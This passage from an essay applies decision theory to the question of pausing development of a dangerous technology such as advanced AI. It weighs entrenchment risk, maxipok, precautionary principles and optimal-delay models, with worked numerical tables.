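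Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, start from the established result that the effect of sunk costs is often larger than the effect of irreversible damage. In a talk under the same title, Sims counted "political inflexibility" as well as sunk costs among the economic irreversibilities. Critics of pausing have a similar concern, and Pindyck also noted that an environmental policy is difficult to change once it is in place.

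Sims and Finnoff revisited the result because it might not hold when damage becomes irreversible beyond a tipping point. They studied the spread of Asian carp towards Lake Michigan. The conventional view is that the fish would be impossible to eradicate once established in the Great Lakes, but keeping them out requires irrecoverable spending. In Sims and Finnoff's earlier analysis, the damage is avoidable if the tipping point lies above the level at which acting becomes worthwhile. If it lies below that level, the damage is inevitable, because the government sensibly waits until it is too late.

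Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, dispute the idea that the sunk costs of environmental policy generally outweigh the risk of irreversible damage. In their model, the balance depends on how expensive the policy is. If cleaning up is cheap, the economy can pollute more now because it has the option to clean up later. If cleaning up is expensive, that option is worth less, and the economy should pollute less now. They conclude that a government that ignores both kinds of irreversibility may allow too much pollution. An advocate of pausing could similarly argue that people have more reason to be careful now if a pause would be very expensive to impose later.

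In Pindyck's models, uncertainty favours delaying a pollution policy because a month's delay adds only a month's pollution, whereas adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost. But if a technology could kill everyone at its first launch, waiting one month too long to impose a halt could be fatal. The models are therefore a poor guide close to the launch, especially if nobody knows how close it is. They fit the earlier stages better, when another month of development adds little danger and an early pause might become hard to lift.

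The losses are also hard to compare. Pindyck could express pollution damage and the cost of cleaner equipment in dollars. For a dangerous technology, one possible loss is extinction and the other is a future without the technology. Sunk costs often outweigh damage in environmental models, but that is no evidence about whether extinction or forgoing the technology is worse or more likely.

### How much risk of permanence is too much

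The two-period example from the previous section can show how much entrenchment matters. Launching now was worth 80. Waiting to learn whether the technology is dangerous was worth 81.2, and never launching was worth 10. Let q be the chance that the pause becomes permanent, whatever researchers learn. Waiting is then better only if:

(1 − q) × 81.2 + q × 10 > 80

This holds when q is below about 1.7%. The threshold is low because waiting gains only 1.2 if the pause ends as planned, while a permanent halt loses 71.2. If researchers can also fix the danger half the time, waiting is worth 90.1 and the threshold rises to about 12.6%.

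The result changes a great deal with the initial danger. The table keeps the other values the same.

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Value of launching now | Highest q at which waiting wins, if waiting only reveals the danger | Highest q at which waiting wins, if researchers also fix it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | None, since waiting loses even if the pause always ends | 2.0% |
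| 20% | 80 | 1.7% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 10.1% | 40.1% |
| 95% | 5 | Any | Any |

When the chance of danger is above 90%, even a permanent halt is better than launching now, so the risk that a pause becomes permanent cannot make launching the better choice. Two people who agree about how often pauses become permanent may therefore still disagree about pausing, because one thinks the technology is much more dangerous.

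They may also differ over how bad a permanent halt would be. If the chance of danger is 20% and never launching is worth 50 instead of 10, the threshold is about 23% when waiting only reveals the danger, and 32% when researchers can also fix it half the time.

These probabilities cover the whole pause. If it lasts ten years, a total of 1.7% allows an entrenchment risk of only about 0.17% a year, and 12.6% allows about 1.3% a year. Other dangers during the pause count against the same margin. If waiting only reveals the danger and q is 1%, launching at once becomes better when the probability of a separate catastrophe during the pause exceeds about 0.6%.

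The calculation also assumes that a pause is as likely to become permanent after good news as after bad. If pauses became permanent only when researchers found a danger they could not fix, permanence would do no harm in this example, because people would have given up the technology anyway. A critic therefore needs to show that a pause could continue after researchers had good evidence that the technology was safe. Stigma, repeated postponement and a demand for proof could each cause this.

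### Would competition end it?

Bostrom doubts that postponement would usually last forever. He thinks competition among several developers or countries would probably prevent an endless delay, because each would fear that another might launch first. The danger is greater when one actor dominates or when an international body has broad discretion over timing.

A commenter on Barnett's essay made the same argument about governments. As the ability to build advanced AI spread to the places with the loosest rules, other governments would feel pressure to lift their own restrictions. Barnett replied that he had called an indefinite pause only somewhat plausible and had never said that a short pause was very likely to become one.

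Barnett's own argument partly supports this reply. If a country could get rich by breaking the ban, and only a world state could prevent it, most pauses would collapse long before they became permanent. Barnett recognised this difficulty. He said his objection could mean either that an indefinite pause is not feasible or that achieving one would have terrible consequences, and that both were reasons not to campaign for it.

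But a pause ended by competition may end at the wrong time, because developers resume when a rival catches up, whether or not researchers have made the technology safe. In the example, a wait that has only revealed the danger is then worse than not waiting. If researchers have fixed the danger half the time, launching regardless is worth 89.1, so the safety work keeps most of its value. Competition therefore guards against a permanent pause, but it also removes the freedom to decline the technology, which the option was meant to preserve.

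A taboo might sustain a ban that competition would otherwise break. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, a commenter thought a taboo on AI could take hold. Barnett accepted that it might stop development for many decades without a world government, but he thought this improbable. He estimated that training an advanced AI would eventually cost far less than cloning a human being, that owners could copy it freely, and that the payoff would be larger and come sooner. The chips used for AI also run video games, so a taboo would have to cover things people now consider harmless. If he is wrong, a long halt would need much less surveillance than he feared, but it would also be harder to end, because no rival would be pressing ahead.

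In response to the worry about permanence, the critic of Bostrom's list argued that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length, and that the world would lift it after reaching a consensus that the technology was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Such a pause would not be permanent by design. But if lifting it requires a consensus, a determined minority can keep it going, however strong the evidence of safety has become. People who fear a reckless launch may welcome that veto, but it is also another way a pause could lead to lasting stagnation.

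## What a rule that puts survival first says about pausing

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If a determined minority kept a pause going forever, people who follow this rule would count that as a failure, just like extinction. Advocates and critics of a pause can therefore both accept the rule, since advocates can argue that pausing makes extinction less likely and critics can argue that it makes stagnation more likely. To settle the disagreement, they have to estimate the chance of an acceptable outcome with and without a pause.

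### The comparison as an inequality

Suppose a society can launch a dangerous technology now, or pause and launch it later, and cannot reach technological maturity without it. Under maxipok it should pause if:

(1 − b) × (1 − q) × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

The right-hand side is the chance of an acceptable outcome if society launches now. Today's transition risk, r₀, covers every way the launch could go permanently wrong, including what Bostrom calls flawed realization. One of his examples is a wealthy future in which machines without conscious experience have replaced people, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

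The left-hand side is the chance of an acceptable outcome with a pause, which requires avoiding three dangers. The term b is the chance that another existential catastrophe happens before the pause ends, which is the background risk added up over the years of waiting. As in the previous section, q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent. The term r₁ is the transition risk that remains when the pause ends. Neither side includes dangers that come after a successful launch, because they are assumed to be the same whenever the launch happens.

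When all these risks are small, pausing is better roughly when r₀ − r₁ is greater than b + q, meaning that the pause removes more transition risk than it adds in background and entrenchment risk. For example, if a pause would cut transition risk from 20% to 10% and the background risk during it is 2%, pausing is better as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 9.3%.

These probabilities describe what people have reason to believe, which may differ from how dangerous the technology really is. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, entering it is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell. He also points out that a risk estimate can be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the transition risk at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly flawed and the true figure is 20%. The overall risk is about 1.1%, mostly because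 of the possible mistake. A confident forecast that a pause will end on time calls for the same caution.

In the earlier example, where a technology had a 20% chance of being dangerous, the chance of an acceptable outcome depends heavily on whether humanity needs the technology. The table gives that chance if every pause ends as planned and nothing else goes wrong.

| Choice | If humanity cannot reach maturity without the technology | If it can |
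|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 80% |
| Wait, learn whether it is dangerous, launch only if safe | 80% | 100% |
| Wait, learn, and fix the danger half the time | 90% | 100% |
| Never launch | 0% | 100% |

If the technology is essential, a test that can only warn people off it gains nothing under maxipok. In the 20% of cases where researchers find a danger, people give up the technology and stagnate, which counts as the same failure they were trying to avoid. In the earlier calculation, waiting for such a test was slightly better than launching only because life without the technology had some value. Under maxipok, even a tiny chance that the pause becomes permanent makes waiting worse than launching. But if researchers can fix the danger half the time, pausing is better than launching as long as that chance is below 11.1%.

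If humanity could reach maturity without a technology, someone following maxipok should give it up for good rather than accept any extra risk, unless the technology would reduce other existential risks. This reasoning might apply to a method for making a particular virus more contagious. It doesn't apply to superintelligence under Bostrom's definition of maturity, which includes the ability to build it. Two people who follow maxipok could therefore disagree about a permanent ban just because only one of them thinks humanity could reach maturity without the technology.

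Taken literally, maxipok favours launching an essential technology with a 95% chance of disaster over a halt that is certain to be permanent, because launching now gives a 5% chance of an acceptable outcome and the halt gives none. But hardly any halt is certain to be permanent, and Bostrom expects a technological standstill to end eventually if the period is long enough. In this example, halting would be the better choice if it had more than a 5% chance of one day leading to a safe launch.

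### Why a long delay costs so little

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* estimates how much is lost when technological progress is delayed. Its opening argument seems to favour going as fast as possible. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Even counting only biological humans, Bostrom estimates that each second's delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

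He then compared that loss with the loss from never settling it. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure can be reconstructed by assuming that a mature civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Starting 10 million years late would then lose about 1% of the total. A fifty-year pause would lose only one part in 20 million, so lowering existential risk by five millionths of a percentage point would make up for it.

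In his 2013 paper, Bostrom gave further reasons why the early years matter so little. A newly mature civilisation would start with one planet and perhaps nearby parts of its solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. It might also do best to save most of its energy until the universe is colder, when some kinds of computation become more efficient.

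The calculation depends on his assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place. For someone who discounted future welfare by even 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of only about ten years.

Bostrom also did not suggest that a pause of millions of years would be safe. The 10 million years are only the delay that a reduction in risk could make up for, and people still face background risk while they wait. At the yearly extinction risk of 0.1% that the Stern Review assumed, a decade of waiting would cancel a reduction of about one percentage point. For someone following maxipok, the danger of a long pause therefore comes almost entirely from b and q, not from the lost years.

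Maxipok also narrows what counts as entrenchment. If governments meant to lift a halt after ten years but kept it for three centuries, the delay would be a disaster for everyone who died waiting. Under maxipok, it would be a failure only if something else destroyed humanity's prospects in the meantime, or if the delay made a safe launch impossible. A critic who relies on maxipok therefore has to show that a halt could last until humanity dies out, which is much harder than showing that it could outlast its deadline.

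### Why a permanent halt is a failure

Bostrom would not be content with a permanent halt, however peaceful. He compares humanity to a rocket, which crashes if it only hovers. Environmentalists often aim for a sustainable state, one that people could keep up for a long time. Bostrom thinks humanity should instead look for a sustainable trajectory, a path likely to lead safely to maturity even if some of its stages could not last.

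The rocket comparison can't be used to work out how fast society should develop technology. Engineers can calculate the best rate at which to burn a rocket's fuel, but Bostrom says the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution. More technology, coordination or insight at a given moment is not necessarily good, because civilisation may have to develop them in a particular order. A pause can be part of a safe path if coordination and insight improve during it. If they stall too, the pause only leaves more time in which something else could go wrong.

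Halting a technology that small groups could build would require strict enforcement, and Bostrom warns about the dangers of global surveillance and censorship. Such a system might block progress permanently, which raises q in the inequality. Or a repressive regime might eventually lift the ban and use the mature technology for its own ends. This raises r₁, because humanity would reach maturity with a permanently spoiled future. A pause can therefore end on time and still leave the world worse off than an early launch would have.

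He also thinks few institutions can consistently anticipate dangers and get their precautions right the first time, which they must do when the first mistake is fatal. Others might use speculative dangers to justify aggression, an oppressive security bureaucracy or restrictions on civil liberties, and he says the result could easily be a net increase in existential risk. So an advocate of pausing who follows maxipok has to consider how well real governments would run the pause. But the same governments would have to manage an early launch, and their incompetence would raise r₀ too.

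### Maximin, bare survival and precaution

Maximin, which Bostrom rejects, ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes, however unlikely. It gives no useful answer about pausing, because humanity could die out after a launch or during a pause, so the worst case is the same. People sometimes get a definite answer by ignoring remote dangers. If the worst result of launching is extinction and the worst result of pausing is stagnation, maximin favors pausing. But the same reasoning would rule out a technology with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, and the pause could never end while any such chance remained. The result would be a permanent halt, which is a failure under maxipok.

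A bare-survival rule, under which people maximise the chance that humanity survives, takes account of probabilities but treats lasting stagnation as a success, so q drops out of the inequality. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition based on extinction alone leaves out other outcomes that would be similarly bad, which is why writers on existential risk usually want a broader concept.

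Whether a bare-survival rule favors pausing also depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose background risk is the Stern Review's 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end it. A hundred-year halt is then safer than any launch with a transition risk above 9.5%, but a thousand-year halt is more dangerous than a launch with a 50% risk. Over a billion years, the brightening sun will make Earth uninhabitable, so people who never develop the means to leave will die. Someone who cared about survival over that period would have nearly as strong a reason to want the technology as someone following maxipok.

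It also matters whose survival counts. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper criticising maxipok, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) discuss a rule that tells people to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. They observe that this rule would give no priority to AI alignment, because machines that killed every human would still carry on a civilisation that humans had started. Someone following it would have little reason to pause AI, while someone who put the survival of human beings first would have a strong reason to do so.

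*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes the payment as a premium "to freeze the status quo" while people gather information. A pause fits this description well, because society gives up some years of benefit to keep the ability to refuse the technology if it turns out to be deadly.

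Similar ideas appear in international agreements and American law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. American agencies must discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action, and courts have required them to consider the environmental effects before making such commitments. A court can also issue a preliminary injunction, which holds up a project until the court has heard the case. An injunction is a closer model for a pause than a ban is, since the court must eventually reach a decision.

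Sunstein contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". In climate policy, acting means cutting emissions now, and waiting means letting them continue while scientists study the problem. These terms can mislead when applied to a dangerous technology. A pause looks like waiting, but it corresponds to acting because people take the precaution before they know whether they need it.

Going ahead and pausing can both cause irreversible losses, as in Sunstein's example of the delayed oil project, and a pause that became permanent would cause a far greater one. A pause preserves flexibility only if someone can end it. A regulator who applies the principle consistently should therefore be willing to give something up to avoid an irrevocable ban as well as an irrevocable launch. Which deserves the larger sacrifice depends on how likely each is and how bad it would be, and the principle does not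 supply those estimates.

Sunstein proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. One of his reasons is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. This is compatible with maxipok, because calculating the expected value correctly would fix the mistake. His other reason is that people sometimes face uncertainty, where they don't know the probabilities, rather than risk, where they do. This brings him closer to maximin, because a regulator who doesn't know the probabilities has little to go on except how bad the outcomes are.

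### Futures between the best and the worthless

Under Maxipok, every future counts as either acceptable or catastrophic, and differences within each group don't matter. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this would be justified only if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, an assumption they call Dichotomy. They think Dichotomy is probably false. In their view, people can also make the future moderately better or worse, and some of those changes could last as long as civilisation does.

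They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody takes the action, and K₀ the average value of the future if humanity does avoid one. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if people do take it. Then:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

An action's existential impact is the part of its impact that comes from making catastrophe less likely. Its trajectory impact is the part that comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Someone following maxipok looks only at existential impact.

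MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If a future without that government is worth 100, the existential impact is a gain of 1 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5. Maxipok implies that people should create the government, even though doing so would make the future worse in expectation.

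A long pause could involve the same choice if it needed a world authority to enforce it. Whether the pause would be worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. If it cut transition risk from 20% to 10%, it would be worth accepting a permanent loss of up to about 11% of the future's value. This matches the highest acceptable chance of entrenchment in the earlier example, because a certain loss of a tenth of the future is as bad in expectation as a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. If the pause cut transition risk only from 1% to zero, a permanent loss of just over 1% would outweigh the benefit.

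The criticism can also support pausing. Suppose a pause would not make a technology any safer, but would give people time to agree on fairer institutions before using it, and so make a successful future 5% better. With a transition risk of 20% and a 1% chance that the pause became permanent, the expected value would rise from 80 to about 83. Someone following maxipok should still reject the pause, because it slightly lowers the chance of an acceptable outcome.

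MacAskill and Assadi suggest measures of this kind: delaying advanced AI through international agreements to give humanity more time to deliberate, temporarily banning space settlement, and writing clauses into major treaties that require governments to reauthorise them.

Beckstead (2013) had made a related objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He accepted that humanity's long-term potential was extremely important, but thought that many actions besides reducing existential risk might affect it. According to MacAskill and Assadi, Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures divided fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time.

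MacAskill and Assadi compare this idea to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. They object that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind.

They consider two other defences of Dichotomy. The first is that value has an upper limit, so most futures in which humanity flourishes come close to the maximum. They reply that there seems to be no similar limit on how bad things could get, so bad futures could still differ enormously in value. The second is that the best uses of resources are so much better than typical ones that only futures devoted to them have much value. They are agnostic about that, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. The total value would then depend on how much each group controlled, and could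 lie anywhere between the extremes.

### Decisions that last

All this matters only if decisions short of catastrophe can have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi think that values, institutions or the distribution of power are at least as likely to become locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct. Artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their goals against the originals. Settlers could also divide up the stars permanently if star systems proved much easier to defend than to attack.

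Power that starts as temporary could lead to either result. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator who secures ten years in office uses them to gain another twenty and develops advanced AI within that time. Officials who enforced a pause could do something similar if they kept access to the technology that everyone else had given up. A pause that also bound its enforcers would be less dangerous because it would deny them advanced AI, which MacAskill and Assadi think could make a regime permanent. However, Bostrom's examples of surveillance and neurochemical manipulation suggest that a regime might become permanent without it.

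A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that even machines could keep a system of values fixed for ever. The reader argued that an AI that kept learning would change its beliefs, and perhaps the meaning of the concepts that define its goals. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, which would give a locked-in society occasional chances to escape. If so, an AI enforcing a ban might eventually let it lapse, but the gains from a pause would also be less secure, because good institutions could drift too.

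### What defenders of maxipok reply

One defence of maxipok is that MacAskill and Assadi criticise a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which cannot be true or false. People should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. A few counterexamples, such as the world government, do not show that another rule would do better.

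The same reader distinguished this from "strong maxipok", the claim that the rule should guide nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially. The reader had previously argued against that claim, so the reply defends maxipok as a first test of a proposed pause. It gives little support for using the rule to override strong evidence that a pause would damage institutions.

The reader also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most arrangements that could become locked in and steer humanity away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, which maxipok already counts. On this view, the world government in the example is unusual because it would lose only 5% of that value. If an authority set up to enforce a pause would probably destroy nearly all of that value by becoming permanent, the chance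 of that happening belongs in q or r₁, and someone following maxipok would oppose the authority for that reason.

The disagreement then depends on how bad such an authority would be. Maxipok would count a loss of 90% or more as a catastrophe, but not a loss of about 5%, which might be the result if people could still live fairly freely. MacAskill and Assadi expect many futures to fall in between, and a dictator's goals could be anywhere from cruel to admirable. But the weaker claim requires only that most lock-ins be severe, so examples of mild ones do not refute it.

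A third defence is practical. One commenter thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision procedure, should become permanent. This is a good reason to base a pause treaty on preventing extinction. But maxipok also aims at eventual maturity, and governments that agreed to prevent extinction would not thereby have agreed to resume development. An advocate who dropped that goal to make a treaty easier to negotiate would in effect have adopted a bare-survival rule.

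MacAskill and Assadi still think reducing existential risk is important, but they want people who care about the long term to consider any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their approach and maxipok will usually lead to the same conclusion about a pause that would substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe. The two are most likely to differ when the technology is only slightly dangerous or the pause would greatly change who holds power.

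### Where reversibility counts

An advocate of pausing who says that a halt can end at any time is making a different point under each rule.

| Rule | What people compare | Where reversibility enters |
|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | The chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe | In the outcomes, because only permanent losses are failures, and in the probabilities, because a pause that is easier to end has a lower q |
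| Maximin | The worst possible outcomes | In the outcomes, and only if the worst one is irreversible |
| Bare survival | The chance of survival | In the outcomes, for extinction alone |
| Sunstein's principle | The cost of a precaution and the flexibility it preserves | As a separate reason to take the precaution |
| MacAskill and Assadi's approach | The probability and value of every future | In the outcomes, because even a small loss is enormous if it lasts, and in the probability that it will last |

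Under maxipok, the power to lift a pause matters only as far as it makes the pause less likely to become permanent. Suppose governments can legally end a pause at any time, but it still has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, while a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If nothing else differs, the two options are equally good. A legal power that nobody would ever use does not lower the risk of permanence, and neither does an expiry date that legislators always extend.

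Under Sunstein's principle, people should give up something extra to keep a choice open, even before they know what they will learn. This is sensible when officials would otherwise rely on a single forecast. But if they have already calculated what they could gain by learning more and changing course, that calculation includes the quasi-option value. Adding extra value for flexibility would count the same benefit twice and make a pause look better than it is.

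## How long to wait: what delay buys and what it costs

Under maxipok, a pause is worthwhile if it removes more transition risk than it adds in background and entrenchment risk. Choosing how long to pause means making the same comparison for each additional year. Safety researchers may remove a lot of risk in the early years, when there is the most to remove, and much less later. The background and entrenchment risk of another year does not shrink in the same way, so at some point waiting another year adds more risk than it removes.

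### The best moment to stop waiting

Bostrom credits a minimalist model of this choice to Binder (2021). The aim in the model is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Suppose that background risk is m a year, that launching today would carry a transition risk of p₀, and that research reduces this risk at a steady rate r. If people launch after t years:

chance of success = exp(−mt) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−rt))

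The first factor is the chance that nothing else destroys humanity during the wait. The second is the chance that the launch then goes well.

To find the best t, suppose the remaining transition risk is p and people consider waiting slightly longer. Research lowers the risk at a rate of r × p. But something else might destroy humanity in the meantime, and a launch now would have succeeded with probability 1 − p, so the extra wait costs m × (1 − p). People should keep waiting while the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal when:

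p = m / (m + r)

The wait until risk falls to that level is:

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m + r) / m)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the risk is already below m/(m + r), people should launch at once.

The acceptable level of risk does not depend on how dangerous the technology was at the start. A more dangerous technology justifies a longer wait because its risk takes longer to fall to that level. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, for example, each doubling of the initial risk adds about six and a half years to the best delay.

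To include entrenchment risk, let λ be the yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent. Under maxipok, a permanent pause is as much a failure as extinction, so λ adds to m, and people should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to (m + λ)/(m + λ + r). Someone who thought a stagnant future had some value would add only part of λ.

The table applies this to an invented case in which the initial transition risk is 20%, research cuts it by 10% a year (so r is about 0.105), and background risk is 0.1% a year.

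| Entrenchment risk a year | Best delay | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 1.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.5% | 12 years | 5.4% | 87.8% |
| 1% | 7 years | 9.5% | 83.7% |
| 2% | under 2 years | 16.6% | 80.4% |
| Above about 2.5% | No pause | 20% | 80% |

Even a small entrenchment risk greatly shortens the best pause because it is large compared with the background risk. An entrenchment risk of 0.5% a year makes waiting six times as dangerous. At 2% a year, even the best pause raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point.

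Overestimating how easily a pause will end is also worse than underestimating it. Suppose people plan a 29-year pause because they think it cannot become permanent. If the entrenchment risk is actually 0.5% a year, their chance of success is about 83%, which is still better than launching immediately. If it is 2%, their chance falls to 54%. People who make the opposite mistake, launching after 12 years when there was no entrenchment risk, still have a 93% chance.

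The table uses a constant λ. If agencies and habits form gradually around a halt, the yearly risk may start near zero and rise. A short pause would then be safer than the table implies, and a long one more dangerous.

### Slow progress and sudden progress

The speed of safety research matters even more than λ. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, the best delay without entrenchment would be about 79 years, but an entrenchment risk of 0.15% a year would rule out any pause. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would fall to about seven years, and a pause would still be worthwhile with an entrenchment risk as high as 17% a year.

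If there is no progress, the formula implies launching immediately at any level of risk, because abandoning a technology that humanity needs to reach maturity has no value under maxipok.

The formula also assumes steady progress, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use decades of delay to make some people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. Suppose research achieves nothing for 20 years and a breakthrough then cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. For the first 19 years, comparing the benefits and drawbacks of waiting one more year would favour launching. But waiting the full 20 years gives a 96% chance of success if background risk is 0.1% a year and the pause can't become permanent. Waiting remains better than launching immediately as long as entrenchment risk is below about 0.9% a year.

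For someone who puts the initial risk at 95%, the same 20-year wait would be worthwhile even if the entrenchment risk were nearly 15% a year. So people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that long halts often become entrenched and still want one. Their case depends much more on whether the breakthrough would happen.

### Counting only people alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom looks for the launch date for superintelligence that is best for people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without it. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

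The first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Under Bostrom's assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy whenever the risk is below about 97%. The threshold is this high mostly because he assumes a long life expectancy after a successful launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom told a commenter that his claim was only about life expectancy and that he did not mean a 97% risk was acceptable.

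He then allows for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before a launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ the chance afterwards, which is 1/1,400. The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

This closely resembles the maxipok formula, except that the harm from waiting is ordinary deaths instead of extinction. The m₁ he subtracts reflects the years of ordinary life people enjoy during the wait. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20%, and a little over nine years when it is 50%. In both cases people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. In the maxipok example with no entrenchment risk, they should wait until it is below 1%.

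The recommended wait gets shorter over time and eventually reaches zero, because the transition risk falls each year while the 19% threshold stays the same. One commenter thought the model might recommend waiting forever, because the average person would still have 40 years left whenever anyone ran it again.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour a shorter wait. With an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that people should wait less than two years if research cuts the risk by 90% a year, and launch at once if it cuts the risk by only 1% a year. The longest waits come from a high initial risk combined with slow but real progress. A commenter who rebuilt the model found an error in Bostrom's table, which gives a wait of about 14 years for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, while his formula gives about 31.

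The assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year has a larger problem. Among eight billion people, it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the real number is about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the population. A constant yearly risk gives the right average lifespan, but it moves many deaths from the distant future to the next few years, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged.

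This matters a great deal for short delays. The harm from waiting at any moment depends on how many people are dying then, so the actual death rate can replace m₀ in the test for when to launch. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay becomes roughly nine to eleven years, compared with Bostrom's eight months. The exact figure depends on how quickly the death rate rises as today's population ages. Bostrom's later calculations use the same 2.5%, so they probably understate the best delay too.

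### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds several refinements. The table shows his results when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay, 20% initial risk | Best delay, 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| People maximise years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| They discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
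| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favors a longer wait here, because the main benefit of a launch is centuries of life in the distant future. If the launch also made life much better straight away, discounting could favor a shorter wait. The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this aversion from health economics.

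The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Someone with ten years to live has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Under Bostrom's formula, with safety progress of 10% a year, such a person should accept a risk of up to about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk has fallen to 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. A prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to the worst off, would therefore favor launching sooner.

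Bostrom considers an opposing view, the "full cup", that living past about 70 makes a life little better. This view would favour significantly longer delays, since a launch would threaten the young with an early death and offer the old little. Bostrom rejects it. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, and he cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it does not show how much anyone would risk for a thousand more years.

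Bostrom leaves entrenchment risk out of these calculations, but it matters less in his framework than under maxipok. If a pause became permanent, people alive today would still live out their ordinary lives. They would lose the same thing as someone who died of old age before the launch, and in his model 2.5% of them already die each year. With an initial risk of 50%, an entrenchment risk of 0.5% a year would shorten the best delay in his model from about nine years to eight. In the maxipok example, the same risk shortened it from 29 years to 12.

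### Why Bostrom prefers a short, late pause

In the models so far, safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom doubts this because he expects progress to be fastest once researchers have a system that is ready to deploy and can use it to speed up their work. He therefore divides the time into Phase 1, before such a system exists, and Phase 2, when developers have one but have not yet deployed it widely.

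He assumes that progress in Phase 2 is rapid at first but soon slows. The table shows one of his schedules, and its last column multiplies out his yearly rates.

| Period | Length | Risk reduction a year | Share of risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | About 4 months | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| 2d | Indefinite | 2% | Falls very slowly |

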